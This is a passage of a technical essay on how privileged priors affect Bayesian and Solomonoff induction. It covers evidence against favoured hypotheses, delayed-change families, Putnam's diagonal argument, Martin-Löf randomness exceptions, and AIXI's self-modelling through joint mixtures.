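The calculation compares the favourite with a single rival whose bias is exactly right. A real agent doesn't know the bias in advance, so it must spread its remaining belief over many possible values, which increases the favourite's lead over each one. Agrawal and colleagues show that not knowing the bias unavoidably lengthens the wait when the true distribution may be arbitrarily close to the favourite. For a fixed $\alpha$, there are sequences of ever smaller biases along which the average wait grows at least in proportion to $\frac1d\log\log\frac1d$,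 slightly faster than $\frac1d$. At a true chance of 0.501 the double logarithm is only about 2.6, so the added delay is small compared with the delay from a 100-bit lead.

### When the disagreement fades

The formula $L/d$ fails if the two hypotheses disagree less and less as time passes. Suppose that the favourite is still "fair coin" with a 100-bit lead, but that the true chance of heads on toss $t$ is

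$$\frac12+\frac{0.1}{\sqrt t}.$$

Toss $t$ provides $0.029/t$ bits of evidence on average. These amounts add up to infinity, so the true hypothesis is certain to overtake the favourite eventually. But the sum grows logarithmically, so reaching 100 bits takes a number of tosses with about 1,500 digits. If the bias shrinks as $0.1/t$ instead, the expected evidence over the whole infinite sequence is less than 0.05 bits, and the favourite keeps almost all of its lead forever.

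Leike collects results that explain such cases. When $\mu$ generates the data, the ratio $\rho(x_{1:n})/\mu(x_{1:n})$ converges to a finite limit with probability one. If the limit is zero, the favourite's weight goes to zero. If the limit is positive with probability one, then $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\rho$, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies to the favourite itself. So if no amount of evidence drives a false favourite's weight to zero, its predictions must eventually become as good as those of $\mu$.

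### Hypotheses that predict the same data

If the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every string, every term in the sum is zero and the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

Suppose that the favourite makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis, but has a prior weight of one half while the true hypothesis has $2^{-20}$. No evidence can change the ratio of their weights, which stays at $2^{19}$ to 1, so the true hypothesis never gets more than about one part in 524,000 of the posterior weight and the agent never identifies it. The agent still predicts extremely well, because the favourite's large prior weight ensures that the agent's total loss exceeds that of the truth by at most 1 bit. Without the favourite, the excess could have been as much as 20 bits.

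Even an agent that uses only one hypothesis at a time can predict well in this situation. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proved that if the truth is on the agent's list, the predictions of the minimum description length method converge to the true probabilities for every future event, even if the data cannot distinguish the hypotheses. Such an agent may use a false hypothesis forever without making worse predictions.

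Two programs that print the same bits may describe different machines. An engineer who repairs the agent has to know which description is right, but the agent's observations cannot help identify it unless the two descriptions imply different observations somewhere.

### A change that never comes

Hypotheses may also agree for a long time and then differ. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, illustrates this with a learner that keeps its hypotheses in a fixed order and always uses the first one that fits the data so far. Suppose that hypothesis number $i$ predicts $10^i$ 1s followed by endless 0s, and that number 7 is true. The learner wrongly predicts a 0 at observations 11, 101, and so on up to 1,000,001. It makes only six mistakes but needs a million observations to find the true hypothesis. If the number of 1s grew faster from one hypothesis to the next, the same six mistakes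 could be spread over any length of time.

A privileged prior can produce similar delays. Suppose the truth is a law that always holds, such as "the sun rises every day", and has a weight of $2^{-20}$. The designer gives nearly all the remaining weight to a family of hypotheses, one for each day $n$, that agree with the truth until day $n$ and then predict a change. The hypothesis for day $n$ gets a weight of $0.61/n^2$, and these weights add up to about one.

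Each day without a change eliminates one member of the family. After $N$ days the remaining members have a total weight of about $0.61/N$, which falls to $2^{-20}$ only when $N$ is about 640,000. The truth therefore takes more than 1,700 years to reach even odds.

| Days without a change | Weight of the truth | Predicted chance of a change tomorrow | Total loss so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
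| 10 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 12 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.7 |
| 100,000 | 14% | 1 in 116,000 | 17.1 |
| 640,000 | 50% | 1 in 1.3 million | 19.0 |
| 10 million | 94% | 1 in 167 million | 19.9 |

Next-day forecasts are good almost from the start. The predicted chance of a change on day $n$ is about $1/n$ until the true hypothesis gains substantial weight, and the total loss is at most 20 bits because the true hypothesis started with weight $2^{-20}$.

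Longer forecasts are much worse. On day 1,000 the agent is 99.8 per cent sure that a change will come eventually, and thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will come within the next 1,000 days. An agent that plans only for tomorrow can disregard the false family, but one that plans for the next few years will use resources to prepare for a change that never happens.

The wait is long because the data provide only about $\log_2 n$ bits against the family after $n$ days. A true hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-100}$ would need about $10^{30}$ days, whereas overturning a 100-bit lead with the 0.6 coin took 3,400 tosses.

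How slowly depends on how the designer spreads the weight over the possible dates. In each of the following cases, the truth has a weight of $2^{-20}$ and the total loss approaches 20 bits:

| Weight on a change on day $n$ | When the truth reaches even odds |
|---|---|
| $2^{-n}$ | Day 20 |
| $0.61/n^2$ | Day 640,000 |
| $0.47/(n\ln^2 n)$, from day 2 | A day whose number has more than 200,000 digits |

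With weights of $2^{-n}$, the family gives a change tomorrow a probability of about one half. The change never comes, so the family soon loses its lead. With the flattest weights, it gives a change on any particular day very little probability, so no single day provides much evidence against it. The agent loses the same total number of bits in both cases, but it identifies the truth sooner when it loses them faster.

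An ordinary universal mixture also contains such a family, since describing "the law holds until day $n$" requires only the law and the number $n$. Rathmanner and Hutter give a corresponding result that, on any computable sequence, the mixture assigns probability below $1/t$ to a wrong next symbol at all but a vanishing fraction of steps $t$.

The $1/n$ forecasts resemble a calculation by Laplace. He believed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days since creation and, as Hutter recounts, put the chance that it would fail to rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. Laplace's rule always gives a chance of about $1/n$, so its total loss grows without limit. As in the urn example, this is because the rule gives no weight to the hypothesis that the sun always rises. The agent with the delayed-change family gives that hypothesis a weight of $2^{-20}$, and after the same number of sunrises it puts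 the chance of failure at 1 in 7 million.

All these figures depend on averaging over the whole family. An agent that followed only its heaviest surviving hypothesis would, on each of the first 798 days, wrongly expect the change the next day. But it would settle on the truth on day 799, when the mixture gives the truth a weight of only about 1 in 800.

### Favourites that contain the truth

A designer may favour a broad class of hypotheses instead of a particular one. If the class includes a copy of the truth, evidence can never drive the class's weight to zero.

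Let $\rho$ now be the weighted average of the hypotheses in the class, and let $v$ be the share of the class's weight held by its copy of the truth. Since $\rho(x)\ge v\,\mu(x)$ for every string, the total evidence against the class cannot exceed $\log_2\frac1v$ bits. Suppose the class has half the prior weight, $v$ is $2^{-30}$, and the truth also appears outside the class with a weight of $2^{-20}$. The class begins 19 bits ahead of this separate copy and can lose at most 30, so it ends at most 11 bits behind and keeps at least one part in about 2,000 of the weight. If $v$ is $2^{-10}$ instead, the class always stays at least 9 bits ahead.

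This case arises automatically if the favourite is itself a universal mixture, because such a mixture includes every computable hypothesis.

The agent still identifies the truth if the data distinguish it from the other members of the favoured class. Nearly all the weight inside the class then moves to its copy of the truth, and the combined weight of all the copies of the truth is close to one. But the weight of the class as a whole no longer shows whether the designer's original idea was correct, because a class that covers every possible outcome will survive any data.

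### Is any positive weight enough?

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that a reasoner needs faith in only two things. The first is that a certain very large ordinal, a kind of infinite number logicians use to measure the strength of proof systems, is well-ordered. The second is that "induction works" has a prior probability that is not super-exponentially tiny. Yudkowsky argued that orderly observations would then quickly raise that probability, even if induction seemed very unlikely at first. Faith is needed only to rule out an anti-inductive prior, which treats each success of induction as a reason to expect failure next time.

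The argument works very well against that opponent. Suppose that an inductive hypothesis gives each sunrise a probability of 0.9 and an anti-inductive one gives it 0.1. Each sunrise multiplies the odds in favour of induction by nine, or 3.2 bits. If induction starts $2^{1000}$ times less likely than its rival, it becomes the more likely of the two after 316 sunrises.

Commenters objected that some rivals make the same predictions as induction for a long time. One cited "the sun rises every day until March 22, 2015", which assigned the same probability to all the data available then. Another pointed out that if you start with 99 per cent on such a hypothesis and 1 per cent on Solomonoff's prior, no sunrise before the date can reduce that hypothesis's lead over "the sun rises every day". The odds change exponentially only over repeated observations to which the hypotheses assign different probabilities.

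One reply was that the critic needs a new hypothesis each time a date passes, and that keeping induction less probable than its rivals in this way uses up the prior very fast. A short calculation supports this. If the agent gives failure a probability of at least one half every morning, each sunrise eliminates at least half of its remaining belief. After $n$ sunrises, at most $2^{-n}$ of the original belief survives. "Induction works" is among the survivors, so its prior probability must have been less than $2^{-n}$.

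Yudkowsky's condition therefore holds for prediction, but a weight can be "super-exponentially tiny" only relative to the amount of data. If observations continue forever, any positive weight is enough, because the total loss is finite, but if they stop, the size of the weight matters. A person who lives for 80 years sees about 29,000 sunrises, so someone who gives induction a weight below $2^{-29{,}000}$ could expect darkness every morning. A hypothesis has this disadvantage if its description is about 29,000 bits longer than a rival's, which is less than four kilobytes of code.

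The claim that data will *quickly* promote induction is harder to defend. It holds for rivals that disagree with induction every day, but not for the delayed-change family, where "the law always holds" took 640,000 days to reach even odds from a weight of only $2^{-20}$. One participant in the thread argued that someone with substantial belief in a single changeover date still behaves inductively on almost all the days before it. This defends the person's forecasts but doesn't show that they will come to believe the right law.

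Another commenter pointed out that a bounded number of errors can still do unbounded harm. For example, a man might be 99 per cent sure that unless he joins a monastery, everybody who ever lived will go to hell on January 1, 2050. Nothing that happens before 2050 counts against his belief, and by then he has spent decades on a mistake. A reply in the thread conceded that one error can always be ruinous, and said that a reasoner who cares about results must avoid especially harmful mistakes as well as having a reasonable prior. The theorems limit only the number of bits an agent loses, and a bit lost on an unimportant question counts as much as a bit lost on one that determines the agent's whole plan.

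Some readers also thought the argument was circular, because promoting a hypothesis by Bayesian updating is already a form of induction. That objection is fair if the aim is to justify induction to someone who rejects it. It matters less to a designer who has already decided that the agent will update and wants to know whether a particular prior lets it recover from a mistake.

### Accounts of the agent's own hardware

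Hypotheses about an agent's hardware often make the same predictions until something breaks. Suppose one hypothesis implies that the agent usually loses its last hour of records if a memory module fails, while another implies that a backup usually preserves them. As long as all the modules work, both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to everything the agent observes, so even a billion hours of normal operation leave their odds where the designer set them. The same is true of hypotheses that differ only about what happens after an anvil falls on the agent, except that in that case the agent doesn't survive to observe the result.

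Engineers can settle the question about the memory modules by disabling a few. Suppose the first account gives a 90% chance of losing the records at each failure and the second gives 10%, the results are independent, and the designer has wrongly favoured the second by 20 bits. Each test then gives an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for the first account, and the odds reverse after about nine tests. Where such tests are possible, a large extra weight does little lasting harm. But an agent that chooses its own actions may avoid them, and then the extra weight remains.

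When damage may come at an unknown time, how long a warning keeps its lead depends heavily on how the designer spreads its weight over the possible dates. Suppose a warning starts 20 bits ahead of the hypothesis that the hardware is safe. If it predicts a 1 per cent chance of failure at every step, about 1,400 steps without a failure cancel its lead. If it instead gives failure at step $n$ a weight of $0.61/n^2$, the lead lasts for about 640,000 steps. The second form therefore suits a designer who wants the warning to survive a long period of safety. However, a false warning of this form lasts just as long, and makes the agent expect a failure eventually even while it correctly predicts that the next step will be safe.

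A very general claim about the hardware, such as "some physical machine produces my observations", is compatible with nearly any sequence of observations. A class built from it will therefore contain a copy of almost every hypothesis the agent could come to believe. No failure test can provide much evidence against such a class, and an engineer can't use its weight to predict which parts of the machine will still work after a failure.

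## When positive weight is not enough

So far, accurate prediction has required the process behind the data, or something very close to it, to have positive prior weight. This condition can fail even if nobody deletes a hypothesis, because the truth may never have been in the class, and a real computer has to leave out hypotheses that the ideal mixture includes. Even where the condition holds, the theorems guarantee convergence only with probability one, which allows for exceptions.

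### When the truth is outside the class

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever and writes down the results, and an agent then has to predict the list bit by bit. The list is a true account of the data, and it gives every bit probability 1. But with probability one, no program can print it, so it has no weight in a universal mixture. The agent's forecasts approach one half, and its total log loss over the first million tosses is about a million bits, compared with zero for predictions taken from the list.

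The bound on regret holds on every string, whatever generated it, so the agent's total loss never exceeds a computable predictor's by more than a constant. Sterkenburg calls this guarantee optimality and distinguishes it from reliability, which is convergence to the true probabilities. He compares it to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that, although nobody can show that induction works in every possible world, perhaps it works wherever any method does. The bound guarantees slightly less than this, because a mixture's total loss can stay close to another predictor's even on a sequence where only the other predictor's forecasts converge.

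Extra weight doesn't remove this guarantee, because the price of a favoured share is the same whatever generates the data.

Convergence can fail badly when the class is small. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent's only hypotheses are "heads 75 per cent of the time" and "heads 25 per cent of the time", with equal weight. Each head multiplies the odds of "75 per cent" by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is unremarkable, and it produces odds of more than $10^{47}$ to 1. The agent is therefore almost certain of a false hypothesis nearly all the time, and it never stops switching between the two, because the surplus changes sign infinitely often. It loses about 1.21 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for the truth, yet its total loss never exceeds that of either hypothesis by more than 1 bit. If a designer gives "75 per cent"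 a 20-bit advantage, tails must lead by 13 before the agent favours "25 per cent", but it still switches infinitely often.

A universal mixture avoids this failure because it includes "fair coin". It can also learn a coin's bias when that bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule is computable and can learn any bias, and after a million tosses its total log loss is typically only about 10 bits more than that of the true distribution. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant. An incomputable truth is therefore not always a serious problem, though it can be, and an agent that predicts with a universal mixture is itself an incomputable process.

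### Wei Dai's objection

In an online discussion, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an agent with a universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong. One example in the discussion was a universe containing a black box that solves the halting problem, which means correctly reporting whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for all programs, so the prior gives no weight to the hypothesis that the box can. The agent will never believe this hypothesis, however many hard mathematical problems the box solves, whereas a person might soon be convinced.

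Yudkowsky replied that the agent would still predict the box as well as the person could. The mixture contains every computable way of predicting, including whatever the person's brain does. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the box reports on programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order. Anyone who knows how many of the first $n$ programs stop can reconstruct the first $n$ reports by running all $n$ programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then concluding that the others never will. For a million reports, writing down $n$ and the number of programs that stop takes about 50 bits. The mixture therefore loses at most about 50 bits, plus a constant, on a million answers that no program can produce in general. Its errors become very rare, but they never end, because a finite total loss would imply that the sequence was computable.

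Dai answered with a betting game based on busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. The sequence is all 1s except for 0s at certain busy beaver positions. A correct bet on a 0 pays so well that it is worth making even when the chance of a 0 is only about $2^{-100}$. After several 0s, the agent still gives hypotheses such as "the next 0 is at twice the last position" enough weight that it bets on those positions and loses. When the real position arrives, the agent doesn't bet on it because its description is too long. A person who recognised the pattern would not have made the earlier losing bets.

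Yudkowsky conceded that an agent that reasoned with logical symbols might make better decisions in such a universe, though not better predictions. Another participant objected that the person has an unfair advantage because they have been told what kind of sequence to expect. A rule added to help in that universe would also do harm in others that look similar. The harm to prediction would be small, since giving the busy beaver hypothesis half the prior weight would add at most 1 bit to the total prediction loss on any other sequence. The main difficulties are that somebody has to think of the hypothesis and that no computer can run the resulting predictor.

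Dai's objection is correct about what the agent believes. Posterior weights are relative and always add up to one, so they cannot show that the whole class fits badly. An outside check that compares the agent's expected loss with its actual loss can. In the example with two false coin hypotheses, an agent that is almost certain of one of them expects to lose about 0.81 bits per toss but actually loses about 1.21. Over 1,000 tosses the difference is about 400 bits, far more than chance could explain, and an engineer who noticed it would want to add a hypothesis.

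### Holding weight back for new hypotheses

An ordinary Bayesian agent can't adopt a hypothesis that somebody thinks of later, because the hypothesis started with zero weight and updating keeps it at zero. The philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" Bayesianism that lets the agent add such hypotheses. In one version, the agent reserves part of its prior for a catch-all, which stands for everything nobody has formulated yet. When a new hypothesis arrives, the agent gives it some of the reserve and then updates it on all the old data. In a simpler version without a reserve, the agent gives the new hypothesis any posterior weight it chooses and scales down the others.

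As de Heide shows in *Bayesian learning* (2021), an agent that receives new hypotheses over time converges to the truth if the true hypothesis eventually arrives and the number of new hypotheses is finite. After the last arrival, it is an ordinary Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the true one. If new hypotheses never stop arriving, the agent may fail to converge to the truth, even after the true hypothesis has arrived.

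Suppose a coin is fair and "fair coin" is already on the agent's list of hypotheses. Somebody proposes "all heads from now on", and the agent gives this a weight of 60 per cent. A tail soon refutes it, somebody proposes it again for the remaining flips, and the agent gives it the same weight. If this cycle repeats indefinitely, the agent's probability of heads jumps to 80 per cent at each proposal, so its forecasts never settle at 50 per cent.

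A limited reserve of prior weight does not prevent this, because a hypothesis invented after the data can fit them perfectly. "Exactly these 50 results, then all heads" gives the old data probability 1, while "fair coin" gives them $2^{-50}$. The new hypothesis then needs a prior weight of only about $10^{-15}$ to reach a posterior weight of 60 per cent. The required prior weight halves with every further toss, so a small reserve can supply an endless series of false hypotheses without running out.

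De Heide proposes giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The agent treats each new hypothesis as if it had assigned those data the same probability as the agent did. The hypothesis's weight when it is added then depends only on its share of the prior, and those shares must shrink because the reserve is finite.

The price of a favoured share explains why shrinking shares are enough. If every newcomer takes 60 per cent, each costs the existing hypotheses about 1.3 bits and the total has no limit. If successive newcomers take 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is exactly 1 bit, because the existing hypotheses keep half of their weight:

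$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac1{k^2}\right)=\frac12.$$

Under this scheme, the hundredth new hypothesis receives about one part in 10,000 of the weight. If it is true, the agent's later losses exceed those of the hypothesis by at most about 13 bits, however many false hypotheses are added afterward. A designer can therefore leave room for unforeseen hypotheses with little extra loss, provided that later ones get smaller shares.

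### Putnam's argument, step by step

The universal mixture includes every computable hypothesis, but a machine that must finish each forecast in finite time cannot include them all. Putnam's diagonal argument constructs a pattern that such a machine fails to predict. Each bit of the pattern is the one to which the machine assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

Laplace's rule gives a simple example. After $k$ 1s in $n$ observations, it gives another 1 a probability of $\frac{k+1}{n+2}$.

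| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit to write next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is 010101…, a pattern most people would recognise after a few bits. Laplace's rule never learns it, because it only counts the 1s, without using their order.

The same procedure works against any computable predictor. The predictor gives each bit of the resulting sequence a probability of at most one half, so its loss on the first $n$ bits is at least $n$ bits. The procedure is itself a program that prints the sequence, so the corresponding hypothesis has zero loss. If the predictor gave this hypothesis any positive weight $w$, the predictor's total loss could never exceed $\log_2\frac1w$. Since the loss grows without bound, the hypothesis must have zero weight, even though no one explicitly removed it.

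A computer can calculate a probability to any desired accuracy, but it may never confirm that two probabilities are exactly equal. Hutter and Muchnik avoid this problem by accepting a bit whose probability is slightly above one half, with a margin that shrinks quickly as the sequence grows. The predictor still loses at least $n-2$ bits.

Adding the missing sequence to the predictor's list does not solve the problem, because the enlarged predictor is also computable and the same procedure produces another sequence that this predictor misses.

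Approximating the ideal forecasts ever more closely is not enough either, because at some point the machine has to stop refining its estimate and issue a forecast. As Sterkenburg points out, if a program decides when to stop, the whole machine is a computable predictor and is no longer universal. If no program can make that decision, nobody can build the machine.

He also proves that no program can even approximate the ideal forecasts from below. If one could, we could extend a string with 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 exceeded one half, then write a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, but at each of these 0s the predictor would have given a 1 a probability above one half, which contradicts its convergence on computable sequences.

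### Neth's dilemma

Putnam's argument also underlies Neth's dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction: the priors that come to agree are incomputable, and computable approximations to them need not agree. They can disagree because each computable predictor misses its own set of patterns. For example, one predictor might use Laplace's rule, while a second gives half its weight to "0101… forever" and half to "fair coin". If the data are 010101…, then after 20 bits the second predictor gives the correct next bit a probability above 99.9999 per cent, while Laplace's rule gives it at most one half. The second predictor's probability that the pattern will continue forever approaches 1, while Laplace's rule always gives this a probability of 0, so more data increase their disagreement.

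Approximations to Solomonoff induction can differ in the same way as these two simple predictors. One approximation might leave out a pattern that another includes, either because they start from different reference machines or because they save computing time differently. Requiring all acceptable approximations to exclude the same patterns would restore agreement, but it would also mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

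A physical machine's every forecast and action comes from the program. It is therefore hard to say what would make the incomputable prior the agent's real one and the program only a tool for estimating it, as a defender could argue.

### What this means for a machine that could be built

The dilemma changes what the theorems guarantee a designer who favours a hypothesis. The limit on the extra loss from a favoured share is the same for a computable predictor as for the ideal mixture, so a share of 0.999 adds at most 10 bits in a real machine too. But this limit only compares the machine with the same machine without the favourite. If that machine fails to learn the true pattern and the favourite doesn't supply it, the privileged version also fails, however small the favoured share.

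In the ideal theory, two designers with different favoured hypotheses can expect their agents' forecasts to converge as long as both favoured shares are below one. In practice, they can expect this only if they also start from approximations that rule out the same events. What the approximations rule out can therefore matter more in the long run than the size of the favoured share.

The order of operations also matters if an engineer saves memory by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below $2^{-40}$. Giving a favourite a 0.999 share divides each rival's weight by 1,000, or about $2^{10}$. If the engineer adds the favourite before discarding, rivals with original weights between $2^{-40}$ and about $2^{-30}$ are lost, although they would have survived without the favourite. The 10-bit guarantee then no longer holds. Discarding first and adding the favourite afterwards avoids this.

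Rounding can have the same effect. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds a share of $q = 1-10^{-17}$ to exactly 1, so a designer who meant to leave the rivals a tiny weight would leave them none. Storing the logarithm of $1-q$ prevents the error.

The machine must also be able to compute the favoured hypothesis in time. An accurate self-hypothesis may be short but slow, because predicting the machine's behaviour may mean running a copy of the machine. If the approximation excludes programs that run too long, it may exclude the hypothesis the designer most wanted to favour.

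### Exceptions with probability zero

Suppose the truth is a fair coin and has ample weight in a universal mixture. The agent's forecasts converge to one half with probability one, but not on every sequence. If the coin landed heads forever, the agent would come to expect heads. That sequence has a pattern, but convergence with probability one does not guarantee that every exception has one.

Per Martin-Löf gave a precise meaning to "without a pattern" in 1966. In an equivalent form due to Levin, a sequence $\omega$ is Martin-Löf random for $\mu$ if there is a constant $c$ such that

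$$M(\omega_{1:n})\le c\,\mu(\omega_{1:n})\quad\text{for all } n.$$

A sequence is random for $\mu$ if the probability that the universal mixture $M$ assigns to its first $n$ symbols never exceeds $\mu$'s by more than a constant factor, however large $n$ is. An endless run of heads is not random for a fair coin, because $M$'s probability for the first $n$ tosses stays above a positive constant while the coin's halves with every toss. A sequence generated by $\mu$ is random for $\mu$ with probability one.

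Some published proofs that universal mixtures converge on every random sequence contained errors. Hutter and Muchnik then constructed a universal mixture, which is a privileged prior, that fails to converge on a random sequence.

The construction starts with a sequence $\alpha$ whose $n$th bit is 0 if $M$ assigns probability at most $2^{-n}$ to the preceding bits followed by 0, and 1 otherwise. This keeps $M(\alpha_{1:n})$ at or below $2^{-n}$, the probability of $\alpha_{1:n}$ under a fair coin, so $\alpha$ is random for a fair coin.

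The favoured hypothesis, $\nu$, is a fair coin restricted to sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order. No program can compute $\alpha$, but a program can approach it through earlier sequences, because better estimates of $M$ only move the estimated sequence later in the order. As the estimated sequence moves later, the estimates of $\nu$'s probabilities rise, so $\nu$ is lower semicomputable.

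At about a quarter of all steps, $\alpha$ has a 0 followed by a 1. A 1 in place of that 0 would produce a sequence later than $\alpha$, so $\nu$ rules it out and predicts the 0 with certainty. At such a step, $M$'s probability for the earlier bits is at most four times that of $\nu$. If $\nu$ has a favoured share $q$, the mixture therefore gives the 0 a probability of at least

$$\frac{q}{q+4(1-q)}.$$

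Hutter and Muchnik give $\nu$ a weight of 8/9 and $M$ a weight of 1/9, which makes this probability at least 2/3. The true probability is 1/2, and the error recurs forever. This proof works only if the weight on $\nu$ is above 4/5, because otherwise the lower bound doesn't exceed 1/2.

Another of their proofs works even when the added hypothesis gets an arbitrarily small share of the weight. The hypothesis's probability for $\alpha$ keeps alternating between the fair coin's probability and half of it. If the ratio of the original mixture's probability to the coin's converges, adding this hypothesis stops it from converging. At least one of the two mixtures must therefore fail on $\alpha$, but the proof doesn't establish which.

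The ordinary prior has such exceptions too. Lattimore and Hutter later proved that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin, as Saarinen reports in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Their argument uses a hypothesis that matches the mixture along the chosen sequence, and so keeps its weight forever, but gives no probability to a 1 wherever the sequence has a 0. At those steps the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one, and the missing probability, which is in effect the probability that the sequence ends, doesn't shrink to zero.

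Saarinen extends both kinds of failure from the fair coin to any computable source that keeps the probability of each bit between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, such as a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Neither failure can occur with a deterministic computable source, because it can produce only one sequence and the convergence theorem covers that sequence.

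These exceptions matter very little in practice. If the source is computable, together they have probability zero. No program can compute $\alpha$, so nobody could produce it on purpose. Even if it did occur, the harm would be slight. The mixture can't lose many more bits than the fair coin, because of dominance, or many fewer, because of randomness, so its errors largely cancel out. Saarinen calls such sequences adversarial and suggests that Solomonoff predictors might still be ideal for practical tasks where nobody is trying to fool them. Putnam's sequences are a more realistic threat, since anyone with a copy of the predictor and enough computing time can generate one.

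Hutter and Muchnik removed the exceptions by constructing a predictor $W$ that converges on every random sequence of every computable source. $W$ is a mixture of proper probability distributions and hypotheses that behave almost like proper distributions up to some fixed length and then stop. As the data grow, more of these truncated hypotheses drop out, and in the limit only the proper distributions affect the forecasts. The drawback is that $W$ is not universal, because it doesn't dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, though it does dominate every computable distribution. Raising the weight of one computable favoured hypothesis changes only one weight in $W$, and the proof still appears to hold.

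However, the weights in $W$ fall much faster than those in a universal mixture. Hypothesis number 1,000 has a weight of about $2^{-1060}$ in $W$, whereas a universal mixture would give it at least about $2^{-20}$, up to a constant factor. $W$ also restricts which hypotheses a designer can favour. For example, it can include "my inputs will end after step 1,000", but not "there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that my inputs will end".

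## Agents that count their own policy among their hypotheses

An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, after every possible history. AIXI's class of hypotheses leaves out AIXI itself, so a designer cannot help AIXI by adding weight to the truth about its own policy. Several theorists have tried to fix this by building a class that contains the agent's own policy.

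### Why AIXI falls outside its own class

AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture. Its forecasts are ratios, which no program can approximate from below, and it must then find the action with the highest expected reward. If the current estimates for two actions are 0.7312 and 0.7311, their order may reverse after another billion steps of calculation, or the true values may be equal, and in general no program can determine which.

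A quantity is limit-computable if some program produces estimates that converge to it, even if nobody can bound the remaining error. This requirement is weaker than lower semicomputability, because the estimates may fall as well as rise. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI is not limit-computable. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is limit-computable, but still not lower semicomputable.

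The methods for adding weight all work within the same class, so none of them gives a world that contains AIXI any weight. (The priors that Leike and Hutter built to lock AIXI into an arbitrary policy are a degenerate exception, because an agent that always follows a simple rule is easy to predict.)

Adding the missing policy to the mixture by hand starts a loop, because the policy depends on the mixture. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides agree, and the mismatcher wins otherwise. Suppose the matcher is nearly sure that the mismatcher will show heads, and so shows heads. A designer adds the matcher's policy to the mismatcher's hypotheses with a large weight, and the mismatcher shows tails. The designer then adds "tails" to the matcher's hypotheses, the matcher switches to tails, and the mismatcher's beliefs are out of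 date again.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the general question in 1993, and game theorists call it the grain of truth problem. A solution is a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that for decades only small classes were known to have this property.

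### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair is to have the hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter use a universal mixture over the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, and call the agent that plans with it joint AIXI. Each hypothesis now includes a self-hypothesis, which assigns probabilities to the agent's next action.

As a result, an action changes the agent's beliefs before any percept arrives. Take two hypotheses with equal weight:

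| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent presses a button | Chance of a reward, pressed or not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 0% |

AIXI updates only on percepts, so it puts the chance of a reward at one half whether or not it presses the button. In the joint mixture, pressing multiplies the weight of A by 0.9 and the weight of B by 0.1. The chance of a reward is then 90 per cent after pressing and 10 per cent after not pressing, so joint AIXI presses the button, although both hypotheses imply that pressing has no effect. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent takes the action that would be the best news about the world. Adding weight to a self-hypothesis in such a mixture also changes what the agent expects from everything else.

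Wyeth and Hutter test the joint mixture on an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as the reward. AIXI's mixture contains a hypothesis that describes this environment exactly, so its total loss on the percepts never exceeds $\log_2\frac1w$, whatever actions the agent takes. For some sequences of actions, however, the joint mixture's probability for the correct next percept falls short of 1 by a fixed margin again and again, so its total loss on the percepts grows without bound.

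A short derivation from the regret bound shows how this can happen. Consider the joint hypothesis "the actions are coin flips and each percept copies the action", with weight $w$. It loses 1 bit on every action and nothing on the percepts, so after $n$ rounds the mixture's total loss is at most $n+\log_2\frac1w$. If the mixture loses $L_a$ bits on the actions and $L_e$ on the percepts, then

$$L_e\le\log_2\frac1w+(n-L_a).$$

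If the mixture predicts the actions no better than it would predict coin flips, its loss on the percepts has the usual limit. If it predicts the actions better, its loss on the percepts can exceed that limit by up to $n-L_a$, the number of bits it saves on the actions. Extra weight on the copying hypothesis reduces $\log_2\frac1w$ but does not limit $n-L_a$. A mixture with a privileged prior is still universal, so, like the ordinary mixture, it fails on some sequence of actions.

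Normalisation solves part of the problem. At each step, Wyeth and Hutter divide the mixture's probabilities for the possible next symbols by their sum, so that the results add up to one. They prove that in any deterministic environment that never stops producing percepts, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches one, even if an adversary picks the actions. So in the copying environment, the original mixture gives hardly any probability to the wrong bit in the long run. Its errors come from the probability it assigns to no further bit arriving. Normalising removes that probability, which is the standard way to represent the end of an agent's inputs, a possibility Bensinger wanted agents to take more seriously. Whether a similar convergence result holds for environments with randomness is an open problem.

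Another mixture extracts an environment from each joint hypothesis and reweights that environment only by how well it predicts the percepts. Because this mixture dominates AIXI's, its loss in the copying environment stays bounded whatever the agent does.

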